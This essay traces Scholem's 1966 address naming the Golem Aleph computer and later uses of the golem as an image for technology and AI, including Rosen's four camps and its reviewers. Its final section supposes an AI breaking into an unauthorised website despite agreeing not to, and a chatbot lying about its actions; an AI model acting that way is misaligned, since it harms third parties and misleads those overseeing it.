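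Scholem also offered little argument. He did not explain how a machine that calculated tides might get out of control. His scholarly work attributed the old golem's growth to the power of the earth in its body, which doesn't apply to a machine made of electronic components. His warning therefore rests on an analogy, that golems have run amok and the computer is a golem, so it needs watching. The analogy depends entirely on the computer's name, which Scholem himself had suggested.

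Still, the joke about sinister possibilities had a real basis, since everyone in the audience knew that physicists and mathematicians had produced the atomic bomb. Collet notes that von Neumann, whom Scholem had just praised, believed a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union was necessary. In 1965 it was reasonable to ask applied mathematicians not to destroy the world, and Scholem addressed that request to the machine's creator as well as to the machine. The speech is best read as a comic one that expresses a real worry about powerful science. It is weak evidence that Scholem foresaw computers escaping human control.

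### Scholem and Wiener on learning

Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* had appeared the year before. Scholem saw a machine that learned as an improvement on the golem of Prague, while Wiener thought learning was one of the things that took machines out of their makers' effective control.

Scholem and Wiener disagreed partly because they compared the machine with different things. Scholem compared it with the golem of Prague, which never corrects itself and, once it starts smashing things, continues until the rabbi arrives. A machine that detects its own errors is reassuring by comparison. Wiener compared learning machines with ordinary ones, whose makers can at least hope to know what they will do.

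A learning machine corrects its mistakes according to a measure of success that its maker has to supply. In Wiener's bottle factory, an idle hour would count as a mistake, but a mountain of unsold bottles would not. If such a factory learned, it would make unsold bottles more efficiently and ruin its owner sooner. Similarly, a golem that learned would have stopped its rampage only if its measure of success had included the safety of the people of Prague. In his congratulations, Scholem assumed that the machine would count the same things as mistakes as its makers do, while Wiener feared that it might not.

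In a passage Collet quotes, Wiener also warned that anyone who hands his responsibility to a machine, whether or not it can learn, abandons that responsibility and will suffer the consequences. Even a golem that only obeys is dangerous if its master stops paying attention, as Rabbi Loew did one Friday afternoon.

Scholem's views may have been closer to Wiener's than his congratulations suggest. He said that a golem might "develop" destructive potentialities, and he asked this one to "develop" peacefully. The request makes sense only if the machine is going to change, and he had just praised its ability to change. Wiener would have wanted to know who would check on it and how often, but Scholem left that to Pekeris.

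## How the address and the golem image have been used since 1966

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a computer that outgrows its makers' control but only embarrasses them. In *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981, the American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent machines to plan its wars. The fourteenth loses interest in strategy, lectures scientists on philosophy and the poor design of human beings, and eventually stops talking to them.

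The Yiddish novelist Isaac Bashevis Singer returned to the fear of destruction in his 1984 essay "The Golem Is a Myth for Our Time". *Just a thought on the Golem*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes his question: "What are computers and robots of our time, if not golems?" Writing during the nuclear arms race, Singer feared that countries trying to outdo each other's golems would end up with some that had a will of their own.

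Marge Piercy's novel *He, She and It* (1991) alternates the Prague legend with the story of Yod, an artificial man whom a scientist builds illegally to defend a Jewish town of the future. His name is the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet, and he is the scientist's tenth attempt. He falls in love and comes to think it wrong to make a conscious being as a weapon. His maker orders him to blow himself up among the town's enemies. He obeys, but he also arranges for the laboratory to explode with his maker inside, so that nobody can build another.

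A character in Umberto Eco's *Foucault's Pendulum* (1988) names his computer Abulafia, after a medieval Kabbalist. In *The Golem Allegories*, Capeller (2017) cites this and Scholem's address as examples of likening Kabbalah to software, which he calls "a major cultural cliché". Lüdicke's *The Golem Lives On*, in the catalogue of the Jewish Museum Berlin's golem exhibition, uses "golem" for any technology, invention or political movement that gets out of control, and cites Scholem's naming of the computer as a precedent for applying the word to AI.

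In *Golems Among Us* (2004), Rabbi Byron Sherwin extended the word further, to corporations, because words create them, in the form of law, and words can undo them. He wanted the law to stop treating them as persons. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that it is not always clear whether Sherwin gets his conclusions from the legend or reads them into it. For example, he defends technology with a Talmudic phrase about becoming God's partner in creation, but in context the phrase describes a judge who gives an entirely true verdict and has no obvious connection with invention. The same doubt applies to most later attempts to draw advice about technology from the golem.

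### Collet on the pioneers, Ambrus on Facebook

Collet is interested in the men who wanted a golem. She sorts legendary artificial beings by how they come to life. Pygmalion and Geppetto only wish for their figures to live, a goddess or a miracle grants the wish, and the stories end happily. She groups the golem with beings whose makers tried to seize a divine secret and whose stories end badly. She puts the computer in this second group too, because she thinks its pioneers really wanted to create an artificial mind. She even suggests that they hoped to reproduce themselves without a woman's help.

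Collet's best evidence is von Neumann's design. Engineers advised him against vacuum tubes, which they found unreliable, but he chose them because a tube, like a nerve cell, either passes a pulse or doesn't. He also insisted on a large memory, which he considered the true seat of reasoning. Since his own memory was extraordinary, Collet concludes that he was trying to build his own brain. The choice of tubes does suggest that he had the brain in mind. The large memory is weaker evidence, since any machine that stores its program along with its data needs plenty of memory.

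In 1972 Jean Roux proposed that a giant computer should first assist the leaders of modern states and later govern society automatically. In 2008 Collet thought that nobody believed in this any longer, and that people now worried about who was at the golem's controls. Collet also predicted that nobody would name a computer Golem again without a great leap in artificial intelligence. The name returned in 2016, before that leap came, with Golem, a project founded by Poles to rent out idle computers. The leading AI companies have preferred names like Claude and Gemini.

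Ambrus took Facebook as his example in 2020. He thinks that the usual views of it leave out the system's own dynamics, since people treat Facebook as an instrument and disagree only about whose instrument it is. The company blames users who abuse a neutral platform, while critics blame its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Posts that arouse fear or anger already spread fastest on Facebook, so to influence the 2016 American election, Russian operatives set up fake groups and posted such material. They did not need to steal any data.

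Ambrus prefers the golem to Frankenstein's monster as an image for such a system because the golem goes wrong without rebelling. Its maker can also be a good man, so a critic can call Zuckerberg's creation dangerous without proving him a villain. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called people's fear that technology will replace them the "Frankenstein complex", but Ambrus prefers the term "golem effect".

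The golem suits Facebook better than Frankenstein's monster does, though "malfunction" does not quite describe what happened in 2016. Facebook promoted whatever held people's attention, as its engineers intended. That is closer to Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing its job, than to a servant who suddenly wrecks the ghetto. Ambrus also thought that Frankenstein's monster might suit artificial intelligence in the future. Six years later, some machines argue and will discuss their feelings if asked, so his preference for the golem is harder to defend for them than for Facebook.

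He takes the address more solemnly than most readers do. He thinks its main argument is that people who create computers may make God obsolete, and he connects this with the phrase "God is dead" in the story of Jeremiah. Scholem did use that story, but he also congratulated the computer's makers and ended with jokes about demonology, so it seems unlikely that he meant to announce the death of God.

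### Rosen's four camps

Michael Rosen, an attorney and writer in Israel, has made the most use of the address. An excerpt from his book *Like Silicon from Clay* (2025) in the Washington Examiner begins with Scholem in Rehovot and ends with Scholem's plea to the golem. Rosen credits Scholem with identifying the critical issue in modern technology, which is how to encourage invention while keeping machines under human supervision.

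In *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, an essay adapted from the book, Rosen (2025) sorts opinions about AI along two axes: how independent the machines are of their makers, and whether their effects are good or bad. "Autonomists" think AI is or soon will be independent, while "Automatoners" think it only extends what people can do. Rosen matches the resulting four camps with figures from Jewish lore. Besides the golem, he uses the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses people and brings out their faults, and the maggid, a kindly spirit that inspires scholars.

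| Camp | View of AI | Some members | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Autonomists | Independent and beneficial | Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen | The golem that protects Prague's Jews |
| Negative Autonomists | Independent and dangerous | Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky | The golem that escapes control |
| Positive Automatoners | A tool that helps if people design it well | Orly Lobel, Yasuo Kuniyoshi | The maggid |
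| Negative Automatoners | A tool that harms through its shortcomings | Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus | The dybbuk |

Rosen takes something from each camp. He wants society to welcome AI, and he wants developers to root out the prejudices in their systems, as an exorcist expels a dybbuk. He also wants developers to have good purposes, and cites Eleazar of Worms, who told golem makers to purify themselves, wear white and never work alone, and Abraham Abulafia, who called anyone who made a golem for personal benefit wicked. He also wants a kill switch, even if a catastrophe is very unlikely.

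He would leave most of the rules to companies and industry groups. Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI have lobbied for regulation, which he thinks should make people suspicious. In a passage from the book quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Will AI Be Our Golem or a Dybbuk?*, he explains that licensing and registration requirements keep out competitors. He puts more trust in voluntary standards, and points to public promises by OpenAI and Google and to associations such as the Partnership on AI.

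The point about lobbying is reasonable, but it also counts against his remedy. If self-interest makes a company's support for a law suspect, it also makes suspect a promise that the company writes, interprets and enforces. Abulafia's standard would also be very hard on anyone who makes AI for profit.

The kill switch fits badly with voluntary rules. Rosen's example comes from a February 2024 paper by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, which proposed computer chips that could show a regulator they were operating legitimately, and stop working if they were not. Rosen presents this as something developers should build into their systems, but in the passage he quotes, regulators would check the chips and could disable them.

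Rosen's use of the legend is also selective. The protector of Prague, his model for the optimists, comes from Rosenberg's stories of 1909. In the version he uses for the pessimists, the golem grows curious and starts to defy Rabbi Loew, whereas in Scholem's version the rabbi forgets to remove the Name. Rosen considers it most important that the golem's maker was able and willing to end its existence, but Rabbi Elias died under his golem when he destroyed it.

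### Reviews of Rosen

Reviewers disagreed about which camp Rosen belongs to. The historian Arthur Herman, in Hudson Institute's *The Golem in the Machine*, thinks Rosen sympathizes most with the Positive Automatoners. Herman is mistaken, because Rosen calls himself "most sympathetic to the Positive Autonomist viewpoint", as quoted in Tevi Troy's favorable review in the Washington Free Beacon. Klavan (2025), in *AI and the Divine Test*, also places him in the Autonomist camp. Herman's mistake lends some support to his own complaint that the labels are confusingly similar.

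Herman's review appeared in *Commentary*, the magazine that had published Scholem's address. He enjoyed the book but was not convinced. Rosen concludes that our better angels must overpower our darkest instincts, and Herman doubts this is any more insightful than what people say at AI policy summits. He asks why Rosen consults folklore and Kabbalah instead of mainstream Jewish and Christian teaching, and why he writes so little about China. He then reassigns the roles, making the American AI industry the golem, China the dybbuk and Judeo-Christian ethics perhaps the maggid. He does this in a few sentences, which suggests that the figures do little to constrain the people who use them.

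Klavan objects that Rosen uses "autonomy", "sentience" and "consciousness" as if they meant the same thing, though a machine might act on its own without feeling anything. The criticism is sound and matters for the kill switch, because switching off something that feels raises questions that switching off a tool does not.

Klavan also disputes Rosen's conclusion that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with using human creativity to make life. The stories Rosen collects end with the creature's destruction, and Klavan takes them to mean that people must not try. The tradition does not fully support either view. Jeremiah's golem tells its makers to stop, but the Talmud does not criticize Rava for making a man, and Isaac of Acre admired Jeremiah's achievement.

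Klavan worries that people will forget the value of their inner lives. Rosen tells of a 92-year-old man who asked ChatGPT for a love poem to his dying wife, and says that the technology unlocked the man's emotion. Klavan answers that people form their thoughts by putting them into words, so a man who lets a machine choose the words also lets it direct his thinking. He bases this argument on Psalm 115, in which people who make idols become like them, and not on the golem.

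### Mistakes about the ceremony

Mark Lilla, in The Wilson Quarterly, dates Scholem's speech to 1969. That cannot be right, because *Commentary* had printed it in January 1966.

Rosen calls Golem Aleph the second computer ever in Israel, but the country had had at least five other digital computers by June 1965. Two were WEIZAC and the American CDC 1604. Corry and Leviathan also mention a Wegematic, which a Swedish entrepreneur supplied to the Weizmann Institute in 1960 and which scientists there hardly ever used, and SABRAC, which a team under the Defense Ministry completed in 1964. The army had installed an American computer in 1961. JTA's *Israel Army Acquires High Speed Electronic Computer from U.S* reports that one computer that the army bought could read 180,000 letters a second, ninety times as many as the computer then in use at the Weizmann Institute. The mistake may have arisen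 because Golem Aleph was the second computer that the Institute itself built.

The media theorist Clemens Apprich uses the address to introduce a book on the history of intelligent machinery. He writes that code brought both golems to life, and he values the golem as a figure that moves between what we consider intelligent and what we do not. He explains the "Aleph" in the computer's name as the first letter of *emet*, the word on the golem's forehead. Erasing that letter kills the golem. But aleph also stands for one, which is enough to explain the name, though Scholem may have enjoyed the link to *emet*. A Golem Bet, or Golem Two, followed, and Shamir, in *Computer Science and Technology in Israel, 1950–1980*, calls the two machines GOLEM I and II. The 1963 headline about "Golem B" shows that people were already numbering the golems.

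### Scholem's comparisons in 2026

In some ways the golem resembles the AI of 2026 more closely than it resembled the computer in Rehovot. Golem Aleph needed a different program for each kind of calculation. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from an enormous amount of text by adjusting billions of numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. It then uses the same numbers to write a poem or check a contract, depending on what the user asks for in ordinary words. Rabbi Loew's golem also did all its chores by the power of a single Name and took spoken orders. Scholem's comparison of the computer with a golem made of letters also fits better now that engineers build these models by training them on text.

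Scholem's reservation about speech is out of date, because chatbots can now hold a conversation. Rabbi Zera recognized that Rava's man was artificial because he did not answer, and in the eighteenth century Rabbi Jacob Emden still held, as Ambrus notes, that a golem lacks intelligence because it cannot speak. Scholem took speech as a sign of spontaneous intelligence, so today he would have to credit machines with some or look for another sign. Klavan would look for another sign, since he regards chatbots as a kind of autocomplete.

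Scholem gave the Rehovot computer too much credit when he said it could learn and improve itself, but the description fits current systems well. They acquire nearly all their abilities by learning, and they now help build their successors.

Scholem was half right about the size of computers. They shrank until they fit in a pocket, but the largest AI systems fill data centers, and their makers have improved them partly by making them bigger. Rabbi Elias's golem also became more powerful as it grew.

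Rabbi Loew stopped his golem by pulling a piece of paper out of its mouth. A popular AI model, by contrast, runs as many copies at once, often on computers that belong to other companies, and businesses come to depend on it. Its maker can still withdraw it, though not without disruption. But if the maker has published the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The chips in Rosen's example might help, but only if manufacturers built them, governments required them and somebody was prepared to use them in time.

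### Is literal obedience still the danger?

Baroff's example of the alignment problem is the golem that takes its instructions too literally, with no sense of context. Rosen's book describes a similar modern case. In a passage that the Washington Free Beacon quotes, he writes that Google programmed its Gemini model to avoid depicting white people. When users asked for pictures of Nazi soldiers or Vikings, Gemini made them black. If Rosen describes the rule correctly, it lacked an exception for historical subjects, and better instructions could have prevented the mistake.

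Better instructions would not prevent every failure. An AI system asked to test the security of a company's website might also break into a stranger's website. If nobody told it which website was the company's, it has behaved like the literal-minded golem, and supplying that information should help. But the system might also break in after being told which website was the company's and agreeing that breaking into the other one would be wrong.

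These instructions leave out nothing that matters, unlike the father's wish in "The Monkey's Paw". The fault is more likely to be in what the system learned to pursue during training. The golem of Prague is a poor image for that because it never learns anything. It is also mute, so unlike a chatbot, it could not lie about what it had done. An imagined case cannot show how common such failures are, but systems can go wrong in more ways than by obeying instructions too literally.
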